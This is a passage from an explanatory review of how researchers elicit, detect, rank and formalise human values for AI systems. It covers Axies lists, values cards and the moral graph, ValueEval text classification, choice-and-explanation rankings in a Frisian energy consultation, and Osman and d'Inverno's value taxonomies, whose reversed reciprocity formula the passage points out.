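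Every value had some overlap with at least one value in the other group's list. For example, "planning for rainy days" matched "technical reliability", and one group's "fairness" was split between the other's "equal opportunities" and "regional benefits". This is a weak test, because a single shared opinion is enough for a non-zero similarity. The abstract describes Axies values as independent of the people applying the method, but the researchers acknowledge that they could not test consistency statistically and that the finding needs a better experiment. An agency that ran Axies twice would probably get two lists that cover similar topics but divide them differently.

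### How the lists compare with Schwartz's ten values

The study then compared the Axies lists with Schwartz's. Two graduate students with a background in technology and policy, whom the study calls "policy experts", rated how much knowing citizens' preferences about each value would help a policy-maker in each context. Crowd workers rated how clear the values were and how easy it was to tell pairs of values apart. They also used the lists to label opinions. Of the 115 workers who completed the task, 72 passed enough attention checks to be included.

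The table gives the differences that Liscio and colleagues report as Cliff's delta. Every Axies score is paired with every score in the other set, and delta is the share of pairs in which the Axies score is higher minus the share in which it is lower. It ranges from −1 to 1, and positive numbers favour Axies.

| What was compared with Schwartz's list | Covid lists | Energy lists |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness for policy decisions in the context | 0.66 | 0.92 |
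| Clarity of each value | −0.37 (not significant) | −0.74 |
| Ease of telling values apart | −0.06 (not significant) | −0.21 (not significant) |
| Number of values workers applied to an opinion | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Agreement between workers | 0.43 | 0.39 |

Axies had its largest advantage in the usefulness ratings. A delta of 0.92 means that in at least 92% of pairs, the energy value was rated higher than the Schwartz value. In the energy context, Schwartz's values, which are meant to be universal, did no better than the lists made for Covid. They did better in the Covid context, probably because the pandemic affected so many parts of life. A few Axies values, including control and representation, were too broad to help much even in their own context.

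These ratings come from only two people, who discussed their disagreements and then rated everything again. They had not helped write the lists and saw the values in random order. But they had already taken part in the 2021 paper's similar experiment, which didn't include Schwartz's values, so they may have recognized which values were new.

Schwartz's values were rated clearer than the Axies values, but the difference was significant only for the energy lists. This is unsurprising, since Schwartz refined his definitions over years and the annotators had only an afternoon. Workers still found most Axies values clear, giving about 81% of them an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. The least clear was "distrust", which one group defined as the view that governments and large companies shouldn't solve citizens' problems.

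Workers nevertheless applied the Axies values to opinions more often than Schwartz's values and agreed more about where they belonged. Longer lists might explain part of this for energy, where workers chose from 13 or 14 values instead of ten, but the Covid lists had only 11 and 9. Agreement was still low overall. It was poor on average for Schwartz's values, and only two of them reached the level that statisticians conventionally call fair. Many Axies values reached that level, and a few did much better. Context-specific values therefore seem to reduce disagreement about which values an opinion expresses, but much of it remains.

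The annotators and policy experts were all highly educated, aged between 20 and 35 and living in the Netherlands, and most of the crowd workers were European. People with other backgrounds might infer different values from the same comments. Liscio and colleagues also point out that a list based on residents' opinions may miss what healthcare workers care about. The people who wrote the opinions had no say in the list, which *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* criticises as passive involvement. A care agency could partly fix this by showing its patients the draft list and asking what is missing.

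The study also didn't test Axies without its AI components, so it's unclear how much the embeddings and the farthest-first rule contribute. People can produce such lists without AI when there is less to read. For *Charting the Moral Universe* (2026), three researchers worked through 1,185 passages from 20 transcripts about data visualization. They extracted 68 "matters of concern", such as accessibility in a chart and humility in a designer, and discussed how to group them until they agreed on nine clusters. The 59,461 opinions in the Axies study are too many to read that way, but a random sample of a few hundred might have given the annotators much the same list.

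### Values cards

Axies annotators infer values from comments that people wrote for another purpose. The Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation, has a language model interview people directly. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, start from the philosopher Charles Taylor's definition of values as criteria people use in choosing that are not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may look for one that is open and allows an intimate conversation. Being open is only a practical requirement, but intimacy is part of what the person cares about, so only intimacy counts as a value.

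Klingefjord and colleagues define an attentional policy as something a person pays attention to when making a choice. The policy is constitutive if the person considers attending to it part of living well. They define a value as a set of constitutive attentional policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice. A values card records these policies under a title and a short summary.

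This definition separates values that share a name. In the paper's examples, "honesty" becomes at least three cards. One person attends to the limits of the evidence for a claim, another to how a listener might misinterpret their words, and a third to whether what they say feels true to themselves. Similarly, a patient's card for privacy might list carers who already know her history and questions she can decline to answer. This card gives the scheduler much more information than the word "privacy" does, though somebody would still have to connect its phrases to data.

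In the trial, GPT-4 interviewed 500 Americans, a sample representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Participants chose one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot: a Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion, a parent asks how to make a son do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. They then discussed what the chatbot should consider when answering. If someone offered a slogan or a rule, GPT-4 could ask what good thing the rule protects, when the person had lived by it, or what someone they admire would pay attention to. GPT-4 then drafted a card for the participant to edit.

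Edelman and colleagues see this questioning as the method's main advantage, because simply asking people for their values would collect statements such as "pro-life". About 97% of participants ended up with a card, including people who started with "Abortion is murder". People whose first answers were more ideological were no less likely to feel that the values they submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about.

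A values card may not help much in predicting a person's choices, even if they recognise the value on it as theirs. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), a language model interviewed 46 people for an hour each. A model given the transcripts then predicted their answers to value-laden dilemmas no better than a model that knew nothing about them. Those interviews didn't produce values cards, and asking people what they paid attention to during real choices may work better, but Klingefjord and colleagues did not test this.

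### The moral graph

To find which of the collected values should guide an answer in a given context, such as advising someone in distress, Klingefjord and colleagues asked participants which of two values was wiser there. They call value B wiser than value A if a person who has learned to choose by B no longer needs A, because B clarifies what was important about A or balances it with other concerns. GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another, and each participant read three and judged whether the character had become wiser. When a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting network of value cards and arrows is the moral graph, which had 85 values and 100 arrows after the researchers merged duplicates.

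To find the best values for a context, the researchers used PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages. A value scores highly if arrows lead to it from other high-scoring values. If some participants judge A wiser than B and others judge D wiser than A, the votes for A also help D. This resembles asking everyone to name the wisest person they know, then asking those people the same question.

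The researchers hoped this would bring out expertise without anyone having to decide who the experts are. In 60 conversations on the abortion question, the participant had had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these was "informed autonomy". As the researchers added more participants' judgments, this value rose in the PageRank ordering but fell slightly in a simple count of votes. This is encouraging, but it concerns one value in one scenario.

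About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought their own value's position was fair after seeing one value that others had judged wiser and one they had judged less wise. In the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, an early report on the same OpenAI-funded project, 71% said the process had clarified their thinking. Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two comparison groups on Pol.is, a platform where people vote on each other's statements, and the moral graph scored higher on every relevant question.

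The agreement about wisdom is harder to interpret. The graph contained only one small cycle, in which following the arrows leads back to the starting value, but 100 arrows among 85 values left few opportunities for cycles. A bigger problem is that GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, so some participants may have been agreeing with a persuasive story. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest using participants' own experiences instead. Equally persuasive stories in the opposite direction would also help test this, by showing how many people still agree.

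Another result bears on how context-specific the cards are. Participants saw cards from their own scenario mixed with cards from the other two, and selected the ones that would be wise to apply in theirs. They selected 38.2% of the cards from their own scenario and 38.3% of the others. The researchers take this as evidence that the values generalise. It also suggests that people were describing how to advise someone well, whatever the subject, and that the abortion question revealed little that was specific to abortion. (The software had already picked cards similar to each participant's own, which would make any difference between scenarios smaller.)

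The trial covered only Americans, and Klingefjord and colleagues did not report on a model trained with the graph it produced. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Research Applications*, an undated list of projects, describes such a model as work in progress.

### Lists written by language models

Language models can now also do the annotators' job of identifying values. *Values in the Wild* (2025) used a model to identify the values in real conversations between people and a language model, and researchers checked the results by hand. This kind of check can show that a value is present in a conversation, but not that the list is complete or that the people in the conversation would describe their concerns in the same way.

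Models generate value labels easily, but consolidating them is harder. In *brief explorations in llm value rankings*, a post on the Alignment Forum, researchers asked a language model to merge the very similar labels in a set of 3,302, which left 2,940, a reduction of 11%. The Axies annotators reduced about 144 values across both groups and contexts to 47, a reduction of two thirds, although they were merging lists that colleagues had made from the same opinions. According to the post, labels such as "legal justice" are also hard to interpret without looking up the questions behind them. An Axies list partly avoids this problem because each value has a defining goal.

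Statistics can shorten a list of values much further. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) arrives at five factors for describing the models themselves: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. As a check, the researchers measured Schwartz's ten values in the same models. Social responsibility correlated at 0.65 with benevolence, self-competence at 0.66 with achievement, and risk-taking at −0.78 with security. Rationality had no correlation above 0.47 with any of Schwartz's values. These correlations make the factors easier to interpret, but the factors describe differences between language models, so a designer shouldn't assume that they suit a group of patients or residents.

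A more direct test is to compare a model's labels with those that people give the same text. The University of Helsinki's *Poking the LLMs* describes a small trial in which a language model labelled the values in passages about artificial intelligence. Its labels were very consistent across runs but far from those of the human annotators, so running the model again would not have exposed the problem. The model did best when the researchers gave it the list of values.

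## How are a person's priorities read from choices and words?

Once a designer has a list of values, the next step is to estimate how each person ranks them. Choices alone can leave the motive unclear, so *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2025) combines choices with the reasons people give for them. If thousands of people write down their reasons, a program has to find the values in the text.

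### Finding values in text

In the oldest method, researchers list words that go with each value, and a program measures how often they occur in a text. *Whose Values?* (2025) mentions a dictionary for Schwartz's values that Ponizovskiy and colleagues compiled in 2020 from Facebook updates, blog posts, essays and book chapters. Word counts take little computation and are easy to check, but they miss values that people imply without using the expected words. They would also probably treat "safe" in "a safe bet" as a sign that the writer values security.

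Trained classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled. *VALUENET* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) provides such a dataset for chatbots that adapt to their users. (A later section covers an unrelated ontology called ValueNet.) It contains 21,374 short descriptions of everyday situations, found by keyword search in a larger collection. Crowd workers judged whether each situation promotes (+1), harms (−1) or is unrelated to (0) one of Schwartz's ten values. The workers agreed 64.9% of the time, and Qiu and colleagues kept only the items on which at least three of four workers agreed.

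Even on these clearer cases, BERT, a widely used language model, was right only 61% of the time, compared with 58% for a much simpler classifier. For power, BERT was right 33% to 41% of the time, depending on the version of the dataset, which is little better than guessing among three answers.

### The ValueEval competitions

ValueEval is a series of shared tasks in which research teams test their software on the same data. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (2024) describes the 2023 data, 9,324 arguments that crowd workers labelled with 54 values. The 2024 task used Schwartz's nineteen values and longer texts. Over 70 annotators labelled 2,648 news articles and political manifestos in nine languages (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, *Overview of Touché 2024*, 2024). The software must identify which values each sentence refers to and whether the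 sentence presents each value as attained or constrained. For instance, a sentence about a rise in burglaries presents security as constrained.

The usual score is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a program's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds. The table shows the average F1 over the nineteen values, using results from Touché's *Human Value Detection 2024* (2024) and from *Beyond Independent Labels* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026), which used an English translation of the same data.

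| System | Year | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best competition entry | 2024 | 0.39 |
| Entry using GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.25 |
| BERT baseline | 2024 | 0.24 |
| Random guessing | 2024 | 0.06 |
| Single trained classifier (DeBERTa) | 2026 | 0.29 |
| Language model given definitions of the values (Qwen2.5-72B) | 2026 | 0.24 |

Scores varied widely between values. The best entry scored 0.63 on protecting nature but 0.00 on humility, which occurs in only 0.2% of sentences. Deciding whether a value is attained or constrained is much easier when the value is already known to be present, and the best score on that task was 0.83.

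Some of the difficulty comes from the labels, which people also disagree about. Before team leaders settled disputes, agreement between the ValueEval annotators was 0.546 on a scale where 1 is perfect, ranging from 0.37 for German to 0.70 for Greek. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), pairs of people chose which of Schwartz's ten values was the main one in each of 1,000 Russian texts, and they agreed 62.4% of the time. *Whose Values?* criticises this line of work for assuming that each text has one true label.

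Models identify values in text somewhat better when given more information. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, gave trained classifiers the whole document instead of one sentence, which raised F1 by 0.025 to 0.038. The whole document didn't consistently help language models, but short notes on what the values mean and how they differ improved both kinds of system. Larger models were not reliably better. The language models tested date from 2024 and early 2025 and were not trained on the task, so their scores are a poor guide to what the best current models can do.

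Schwartz's circle has been of limited use for this task. In *Beyond Independent Labels*, a program adjusted the classifier's output by favouring labels that are neighbours on the circle and penalising labels from opposite sides. This changed the labels on about 2.5% of sentences and left F1 almost the same. The adjusted labels fit the theory slightly better, but only by a measure that the researchers had derived from the circle. The researchers also spaced the values equally, and Schwartz's own warning about distances gives some reason to doubt that spacing.

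### Moving to a new topic

A classifier trained on one topic may depend on words that mean something else in another topic or never occur there. *Cross-Domain Classification of Moral Values* (Liscio et al., 2022) tested how well BERT transfers between seven topics. The model could apply some of what it had learned to a new topic, but training on the new topic could make it forget the old ones.

The Frisian data described below shows how this dependence might arise. Annotators found the value "leadership" 458 times in residents' comments on energy policy, 349 of them in comments on one option, that the municipality should take the lead. A classifier could do well on this data by labeling any mention of the municipality as leadership, but the same rule would produce mistakes on a consultation about nursing homes.

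Even a classifier that perfectly detected the values mentioned in a text would not reveal anyone's priorities. Yeste and Rosso warn against treating a detected value as evidence that a person holds it. A journalist who reports on burglaries, for example, may refer to security often but rank it last among their own values. To infer priorities from mentions, a program needs information about who is speaking and what decision they are explaining.

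### From points to a ranking

Liscio and colleagues had both people's choices and their written explanations from a consultation on energy policy in Súdwest-Fryslân, the municipality whose residents' comments were also used in the Axies study. In April and May 2020, 1,376 participants each divided 100 points among six policy options and could explain in writing why they supported an option. Of these participants, 876 wrote a total of 3,229 explanations. Annotators had identified 18 values in the explanations, and the study used five of the most frequent: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

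To connect points with values, the study uses a value-option matrix. This is a table with a row for each value and a column for each option, containing 1 if the value is relevant to the option and 0 if it isn't. Everyone starts with the same matrix, which has a 1 wherever at least 20 explanations for an option mentioned the value. The program then calculates a total for each value:

U(*v*) = sum over all options *o* of VO(*v*, *o*) × *c*(*o*)

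Here VO(*v*, *o*) is the entry in the matrix and *c*(*o*) is the number of points the person gave to option *o*. The next table shows the calculation for a participant who divided her points 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20.

| | Municipality leads | Residents do it themselves | Market decides | Large-scale generation in a few places | Energy storage | Major national supplier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
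| *Points given* | *10* | *20* | *30* | *20* | *0* | *20* | |
| Cost-effectiveness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Nature and landscape | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 70 |
| Leadership | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 80 |
| Self-determination | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 30 |

Her ranking is therefore cost-effectiveness, cooperation, nature and landscape, leadership, self-determination. The program keeps only this order and discards the totals. (What a ranking allows a program to calculate is a question for a later section.)

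Much of this ranking was fixed before she assigned any points. Cost-effectiveness is relevant to every option, so its total is always the maximum, and a ranking based on choices alone puts it first or joint first for everyone. Every option that counts towards leadership also counts towards cooperation, so leadership can never rank above cooperation. For the same reason, self-determination can never rank above nature and landscape.

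The first two options count towards all five values, so points given to them raise every total equally and can't affect the order. On average, participants gave these two options more than half of their points. Someone who gave all 100 points to "residents do it themselves" would appear to have no preference among the five values, because the matrix has a 1 for each of them. Yet 305 explanations for that option mentioned self-determination and only 29 mentioned nature and landscape.

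### Letting explanations correct the choices

Liscio and colleagues give written explanations priority when they conflict with choices. Their premise comes from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who holds that valuing is "deliberatively consequential", meaning that someone who values a thing treats it as a reason when it bears on a decision. An earlier version of the study, *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System* (Siebert, Liscio and colleagues, 2022), gives the example of Alice. If she values online privacy, she should bring it up when friends discuss careless use of social media. She can still post a photo of her conference talk because recognition matters more to her that day. But if privacy never counts as a reason for her, she probably doesn't value it. So if people choose by weighing their values, those values should show up in their explanations.

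The study bases three corrections on this premise, one of which only breaks ties. For example, if a participant divides her points 30, 40, 10, 20, 0 and 0, leadership and cooperation both total 80. If she mentions cooperation but never leadership, the program ranks cooperation higher.

Another deals with conflicts between choices and explanations. Suppose the participant in the table wrote just one explanation, that she supports large-scale generation in a few places because it spares the landscape elsewhere. Her choices rank cost-effectiveness above nature and landscape, but she didn't mention cost. The program therefore treats cost as irrelevant to this option for her and changes that entry in her matrix from 1 to 0. Cost-effectiveness falls from 100 to 80 and ties with cooperation for first place. Nature and landscape stays third, with 70.

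The remaining correction compares a person's explanations with each other. If she supports the municipality's leadership by citing leadership, and residents' own projects by citing self-determination, the two explanations imply opposite orders of these values. The program assumes that each value was relevant only to the option for which she cited it. With the points in the table, leadership falls from 60 to 40 and self-determination from 30 to 20, so the ranking doesn't change. The correction also hardly changed the average ranking in the study.

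The combined method resolves contradictions between explanations first, then conflicts with choices, then ties. It only removes 1s from the matrix, reducing them from 21 to about 16 on average. For example, if someone supports energy storage and cites cooperation, cost-effectiveness loses its points for storage but cooperation doesn't gain them, because its entry for storage was already 0. The method also treats silence as evidence. A resident who gives one reason in a short comment may have left out others, so that silence is weaker evidence than Alice's never raising privacy in any discussion.

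The data include no objections, because participants explained only the options to which they gave points. Someone who gave no points to large-scale generation because turbines would spoil the view had nowhere to say so.

### Do the rankings match what human readers infer?

To test the methods, the researchers had two evaluators read participants' choices and explanations and judge which of two values mattered more to each person. The evaluators knew the consultation but not how the methods worked. The researchers picked the pairs of values from rankings on which the methods differed. The evaluators made 1,047 comparisons. In 281, they answered that they didn't know, leaving 766.

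Both evaluators judged the same pair for the same person in 269 cases, and they agreed in only 122 of them (45%). After allowing for chance, their agreement was 0.247 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In the 122 cases where they agreed, the combined method matched their judgment 2.64 times as often as the method that used choices alone.

This is good evidence that the explanations contain information that the points don't. It is much weaker evidence for the corrections, because counting how often each person mentioned each value did almost as well as the combined method. Choices alone were also a weak baseline, because the matrix puts cost-effectiveness at the top for everyone. On average, leadership ranked last by choices alone and first by counting mentions, probably because most mentions of it came with the most popular option, whose points count equally towards all five values.

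Siebert and colleagues reported a ratio of 3.31 from the same number of comparisons. Their matrix also marked cooperation as relevant to large-scale generation, although only 17 explanations connected the two, fewer than the 20 required. If that one entry accounts for the difference, the result depends heavily on the starting matrix.

The researchers used the same starting matrix for everyone so that they could see how far each method tailored it to individuals. They suggest that participants' own statements about their values could provide a better starting point. They also acknowledge that the best way to evaluate the rankings would be to ask the participants. The experiment instead measures agreement with two people who read the comments, and those two agreed with each other on fewer than half of the pairs.

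### Questioning the most inconsistent participants first

When someone's choices and explanations imply different rankings of values, either the software has misread the explanation or the person is inconsistent. An agent could ask which it is, but people have limited patience for follow-up questions. Liscio and colleagues proposed starting with the participants whose two rankings differ most, assuming they would reveal the biggest mistakes.

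They measured the difference with the Kemeny distance, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

d = ½ × sum over all *j* and *k* of |x(*j*, *k*) − y(*j*, *k*)|

In the first ranking, x(*j*, *k*) is 1 if value *j* is above value *k*, −1 if it is below and 0 if they tie, and y(*j*, *k*) is defined the same way for the second ranking. A pair ranked in opposite orders adds 2 to the distance, and a pair tied in only one ranking adds 1. Five values form ten pairs, so the maximum distance is 20. The average distance between the ranking from choices alone and the ranking from explanations alone was 8.0.

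The experiment simulated the questioning by using existing annotations as if the participants had supplied them. A Dutch language model learned to label explanations with values, starting from the labels of 10% of participants and receiving the correct labels for another 39 people in each round. The researchers compared their strategy with choosing people at random and with uncertainty sampling, a standard method that picks the texts for which the model's predicted labels are least certain.

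The new strategy did not clearly outperform either of the other two. Under all three, once the model had about 30% of the explanations, its F1 score approached the 0.64 it achieved with all the training data. The estimated rankings also improved at a similar rate under all three.

The distance measure may be part of the problem. The participant who wrote only about the landscape has an explanation-based ranking with nature and landscape first and the other four values tied. Its distance from her choice-based ranking is 10, which is above average, but 6 of those points come from ties between values she never mentioned. The strategy tended to select people who had written less than average, so each round gave the model fewer texts to learn from. A measure that ignored ties might find people who actually contradict themselves.

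Mislabelled explanations seem to affect the rankings less than the choice of evidence does. When a model was trained on all the explanations and then relabelled them, its mistakes moved the combined method's rankings by an average of 1.88, while the distance between rankings from choices and rankings from explanations was 8.0. The model's mistakes on new explanations would probably have a larger effect, because it had been trained on these.

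### What if the stated reasons are rationalisations?

Giving priority to people's explanations assumes that these are their real reasons for choosing. Jonathan Haidt, one of the developers of Moral Foundations Theory, argued in 2001 that moral choices rest on intuition rather than reasoning. If so, people may come up with their reasons afterwards, and will tend to choose ones that sound good. A resident who wants cheap electricity might write about the landscape because it seems less selfish. The corrections would then move her ranking away from her real priorities, and the two evaluators couldn't detect this because they read the same comment.

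Liscio and colleagues reply that they study valuing as a deliberative process, to support public participation and make it more legitimate, and aren't trying to model how individuals make moral decisions. This is a reasonable answer for a municipality that has to justify its policy to residents, since the reasons people are willing to give in public matter for that purpose even if they are incomplete.

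The paper also says that knowing which values motivated citizens will inform similar future decisions, because priorities tend to be stable. The reply is less convincing for this use, because the rankings must then predict what people will support, and a rationalisation may predict that badly. The premise applies only if people choose by weighing their values, and the method doesn't check whether they did.

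Liscio (2023) accepts part of the objection, arguing that computation alone can't infer people's values because reasoning about values is difficult and largely implicit. Liscio proposes helping people reflect, for instance by showing them where their choices and explanations conflict and letting them revise either. No participant in the Frisian study had this opportunity. Reflection might produce more accurate rankings or just more polished rationalisations. A study could test this by checking whether the revised rankings predict people's choices in a later consultation better than the original ones.

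## How is an abstract value tied to things an agent can observe?

A scheduler may store a patient's ranking of privacy above punctuality and still be unable to protect her privacy, because nothing in its data is called "privacy". The data show who opened which record and when each carer arrived. Linking the name of a value to something observable is called grounding. The scheduler's grounding for privacy was a count of the people who newly read a record. Most values are harder to ground, and people who agree on the name of a value may want a program to check different things.

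### The value taxonomy

*A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d’Inverno, 2024) uses a graph called a value taxonomy to link general value concepts to checkable conditions below them. The taxonomy is V = (N, E, I), where N is the set of nodes, E is the set of edges and I is a function that assigns importance to nodes.

Some nodes are labels, such as "fairness" or "reciprocity". The others, called property nodes, are conditions that a program can check, for instance that a member of a community has offered help more often than she has asked for it. Each edge runs from a parent to a more specific child, and following the edges never leads back to the start, so the graph is directed and acyclic. It doesn't have to be a tree, because a node such as "equal treatment" can be a child of both "social justice" and "equality".

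Property nodes must be leaves, meaning they have no children. In their longer companion paper, Osman and d'Inverno explain that a concrete condition can hardly be more general than an abstract concept. One property could sensibly sit above another if it covered everything the other covers, but a program would have to verify that. It would also be unclear whether properties deeper in the graph should count for less. A label can also be a leaf, but then the program cannot assess it.

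The importance function gives a node a number or leaves its importance undefined. Osman and d'Inverno use numbers from −1 (opposition) through 0 (indifference) to 1 (utmost importance). They wanted to allow degrees of opposition, for which Schwartz's survey has only one rating. The model also permits other choices, such as ranking the nodes or giving each one a range of numbers.

### Why a parent's importance is an average

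Osman and d'Inverno call the importances in a taxonomy coherent if each parent's importance is an aggregation of its children's. They argue that the aggregation should meet three conditions:

- **Symmetry:** the order in which someone lists the children makes no difference.
- **Idempotence:** if all the children have the same importance, the parent has it too.
- **Monotonicity:** raising a child's importance never lowers the parent's.

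These conditions limit the result to a kind of average. Suppose three children have importances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. If all three had 0.2, the parent would have 0.2 by idempotence. Raising two of them to 0.5 and 0.8 cannot lower the parent's importance, by monotonicity, so it is at least 0.2. The same argument starting from 0.8 shows that it is at most 0.8. The parent's importance therefore lies between those of its least and most important children, and by symmetry the order in which the children are listed does not affect it.

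The conditions don't single out the ordinary mean, however. The median meets all three, and so do the minimum and the maximum. Osman and d'Inverno choose the mean as one possible implementation, and this choice has an odd consequence. Suppose a patient's privacy has one child, restricting who reads her record, with an importance of 0.9. If someone adds a second child, keeping her name off the carers' printed rota, with an importance of 0.1, the importance of privacy drops to 0.5. She cares about her record as much as before. With the maximum, privacy would have stayed at 0.9. (A later section asks whether importances are the kind of number that anyone may average.)

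People rarely supply a number for every node, so the companion paper includes an algorithm that fills the gaps. It works through the graph repeatedly until nothing changes:

- If a parent and all but one of its children have numbers, the remaining child gets the number that makes the average right.
- If several children lack numbers and nothing below them has one, they share what is left equally.
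- If a parent lacks a number, it gets the average of its children's. Where only some children have numbers, the algorithm averages those and gives the others the same figure, unless there are numbers further down that it has to take into account first.
- If a parent's number contradicts its children's, the algorithm reports an error and stops.

For example, if privacy has an importance of 0.6 and one of its two children has 0.9, the other gets 2 × 0.6 − 0.9 = 0.3. But if privacy has 0.9 and one child has 0.2, the other gets 1.6, which is off the scale. The published pseudocode has no check for this.

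### What fairness meant to two communities

Osman and d'Inverno's main example is uHelp, an app developed at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Barcelona. People use it to find everyday help within their social network, such as the loan of chairs for a party. Fairness came up as an important value in design meetings with potential users.

A community of single mothers understood fairness as balanced give and take, because they didn't want members who kept asking for help and never offered any. This didn't suit a second community, in which volunteers help older people, who mostly ask for help and aren't expected to give it. There, fairness meant dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. The resulting taxonomy, in the companion paper's version, has two main branches:

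- Fairness
  - Reciprocity
    - Balanced give and take
      - *p1:* a member's requests are proportionate to her offers of help
      - *p2:* a member's requests are proportionate to the times she was chosen to help
  - Fair treatment
    - Balanced division of labour
      - *p3:* volunteers have roughly equal numbers of tasks
    - Fitting reward (no property yet)

Osman and d'Inverno imagine that the designers started with p2. If the app used p2 to decide who may ask for help, it would bar someone who often volunteered but was never chosen. The designers would then add p1, which counts offers to help.

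The taxonomy for context *c*, (N, E, I*c*), has the same nodes and edges as the general taxonomy but its own importance function. If a community needs a new concept, designers first add it to the general graph, where other communities can find it. A property that a community considers irrelevant gets an importance of 0. In the worked example, the single mothers see the newer branch, like it and adopt p3 alongside p1.

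| Property | Single mothers | Volunteers helping older people |
|---|---|---|
| p1 (requests and offers) | 0.8 | 0 |
| p2 (requests and times chosen) | 0 | 0 |
| p3 (even division of tasks) | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The zeros lower the averages of nodes higher up. Osman and d'Inverno write that in the second community the upper nodes inherit the 0.9 of p3. But their algorithms, followed in the published order, give fairness 0.45, the average of 0 for reciprocity and 0.9 for fair treatment. Fairness gets 0.9 only if one removes the irrelevant branch before averaging. The published procedure removes it afterwards, to make the diagram easier to read.

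*A computational framework of human values for ethical AI* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2023), an earlier draft, had a stranger result. In it, the second community gave p1 and p2 an importance of −0.5, because balanced give and take was unwanted there as well as irrelevant. The draft also gave 0 to any leaf without a property, which in that version was "equal pay". Reciprocity then has −0.5, equal treatment has (0.9 + 0) / 2 = 0.45, and fairness has −0.025. The community therefore appears very slightly against fairness, although it rejected only one interpretation of it.

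A program evaluates behaviour using only the property nodes, so these errors wouldn't change its results. But they would mislead people, and Osman and d'Inverno defend the upper part of the graph mainly as a way to help people discuss what their values mean.

### A formula that is the wrong way round

Osman and d'Inverno define the first property as

p1: requests / offers > 1

This is true of members who ask for more help than they offer, which is the opposite of what the single mothers wanted. The paper also defines a degree of satisfaction, from −1 to 1, that rises with the ratio R. It equals R − 1 when R is 1 or less, and (R − 1) / (max R − 1) when R is above 1, where max R is the highest ratio the designer allows for. The table applies these formulas to three invented members, with max R set to 5.

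| Member | Requests | Offers | Ratio | Does p1 hold? | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | No | −0.8 |
| Berta | 5 | 5 | 1 | No | 0 |
| Carla | 10 | 2 | 5 | Yes | 1 |

Carla gets the best possible score, while Ana, the most generous of the three, gets the worst. A member who asks ten times and never offers, the kind of person the single mothers were worried about, gets no score because the program would have to divide by zero.

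The formula appears in the May 2023 draft, the February 2024 companion paper, the May 2024 conference proceedings and the February 2026 revision, so it isn't a misprint in one version. All four also describe fairness in words as not asking for more help than one offers. Their formal definition of a taxonomy gives a correct property as an example, that a member's offers outnumber her requests.

The 2023 draft had another sign error, in the satisfaction formula for p3, which gave positive scores to very uneven divisions of work. The sentence next to it said that these scores should be negative, and the later versions include the missing minus sign. The error in p1 is harder to spot because the sentence next to the formula also says that satisfaction rises with the ratio. To notice it, a reader has to compare the formula with what the single mothers wanted.

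The paper's numerical example doesn't expose the error either, because it doesn't count any requests or offers. It assigns a satisfaction of 0.5 for p1 to a community that encourages people to volunteer. By the printed formula, more volunteering would lower the ratio and therefore the satisfaction.

Osman and d'Inverno present p1 as an illustration, so the mistake may not have affected anyone who used the app. If an app used such a property to block low scorers from asking for help, generous members like Ana would soon complain. But if a program only reported an overall score for the community, the mistake could go unnoticed for years, because the parts the community had discussed (the labels, edges and importances) would all look right.

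Replacing p1 with "requests ≤ offers" would correct the direction and avoid dividing by zero, but it would not settle what "proportionate" means. Someone who constantly offers help and never asks for any would satisfy the corrected condition, though her requests are hardly in proportion to her offers.

### Grounding as an ordering

A designer can also ground a value without writing down what to count. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) defines the meaning of each value as a weak order over a set of options or outcomes. A weak order ranks everything in the set and allows ties. The notation *e* ≼*v* *e*′ means that *e*′ is at least as aligned with value *v* as *e* is. The grounding of a set of values is the set of these orders, one for each value.

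A function A*v* represents the order if it gives higher numbers to better-aligned outcomes and equal numbers to ties:

*e* ≼*v* *e*′ if and only if A*v*(*e*) ≤ A*v*(*e*′)

Take three possible outcomes for the late carer's patient.

| Outcome | Punctuality | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Regular carer arrives 24 minutes late | Worst | Best |
| Substitute arrives 10 minutes late | Middle | Tied for worst |
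| Substitute arrives on time | Best | Tied for worst |

Arrivals 24, 10 and 0 minutes late can be ordered by punctuality with the scores −24, −10 and 0, but the scores 1, 2 and 3 represent the same order. The grounding contains only the order, so it doesn't determine whether reducing lateness from 24 minutes to 10 matters more than reducing it from 10 to 0.

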